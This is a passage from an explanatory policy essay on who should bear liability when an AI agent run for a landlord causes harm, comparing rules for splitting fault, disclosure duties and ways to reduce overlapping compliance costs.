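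The agent's builder is an easier target for a rule. Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent or system is generally best placed to reduce its risks and can spread the cost through its prices. But the builder may have told landlords to have a person check any message about gas, and this landlord may have ignored the instruction. The European think tank interface adds that an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that anybody could have prevented the harm.

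Making the companies share information helps only a little. The model's developer could send the builder forty pages on its limitations without mentioning engineers' reports, because the developer has probably never tested the model on one. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties don't adequately solve the problem of divided responsibility.

California has already barred companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but this doesn't determine which company pays. Anita Srinivasan wants legislators to settle that in advance and lists three options. They are meant for agents from different developers that end up working together, but they apply just as well to the boiler. Suppose a court would put 20% of the fault on the model's developer, 50% on the builder and 30% on the landlord, and the builder has gone bankrupt without insurance:

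| Rule | What the tenant recovers |
|---|---|
| Each company pays its own share | $150,000 |
| Any company at fault can be made to pay everything (joint and several liability) | $300,000 |
| The builder is presumed to be mainly responsible | Perhaps nothing, unless she proves that another company was at fault |

Joint and several liability is best for the tenant, who had no say in these arrangements. But it could make a wealthy AI developer pay for a landlord's carelessness, and the developer might then refuse to sell to small builders. The presumption would be simpler for a court and would work well enough if builders had to carry insurance.

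interface suggests learning from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is sufficiently autonomous. The comparison is useful but incomplete. A passenger doesn't configure the car, whereas a landlord chooses which inbox the agent answers and which bank account it can use.

### The cost of overlapping rules

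Because each proposal has merit, legislators could adopt several. If four rules each cost a landlord $5,000 a year, a company with 40 apartments would pay $500 per apartment annually, and one with 4,000 would pay $5. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that heavy compliance work tends to move decisions about AI to senior managers, while the benefits of a new technology often come from employees trying things out. They also expect states to define the same technical terms differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in the next.

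Some overlap is justified. A test for bias in the tenant ranking won't detect duplicate payments, so a company that uses one agent for both jobs needs both checks. But proving the same thing repeatedly is wasteful, so a company should only have to run a test once for all the frameworks that require it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link the leaking of personal data to seven frameworks and argue that one finding can serve as evidence for all of them. They cite published results in which an older version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in none of the trials when the prompt contained no examples of such a leak, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three.

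EU law already allows something similar for medical devices, where a single qualified body can check a product against both the device rules and the AI Act. A general certificate is less useful because, according to Darapaneni and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows that a company has an audited process for managing AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe.

The best document for the Denver company to share is probably a short list of what its agent can read, send, pay and change, and who approved each item. Its bank, its insurer, a court and the attorney general could all use the same list, and a landlord with forty apartments could write it in an afternoon.
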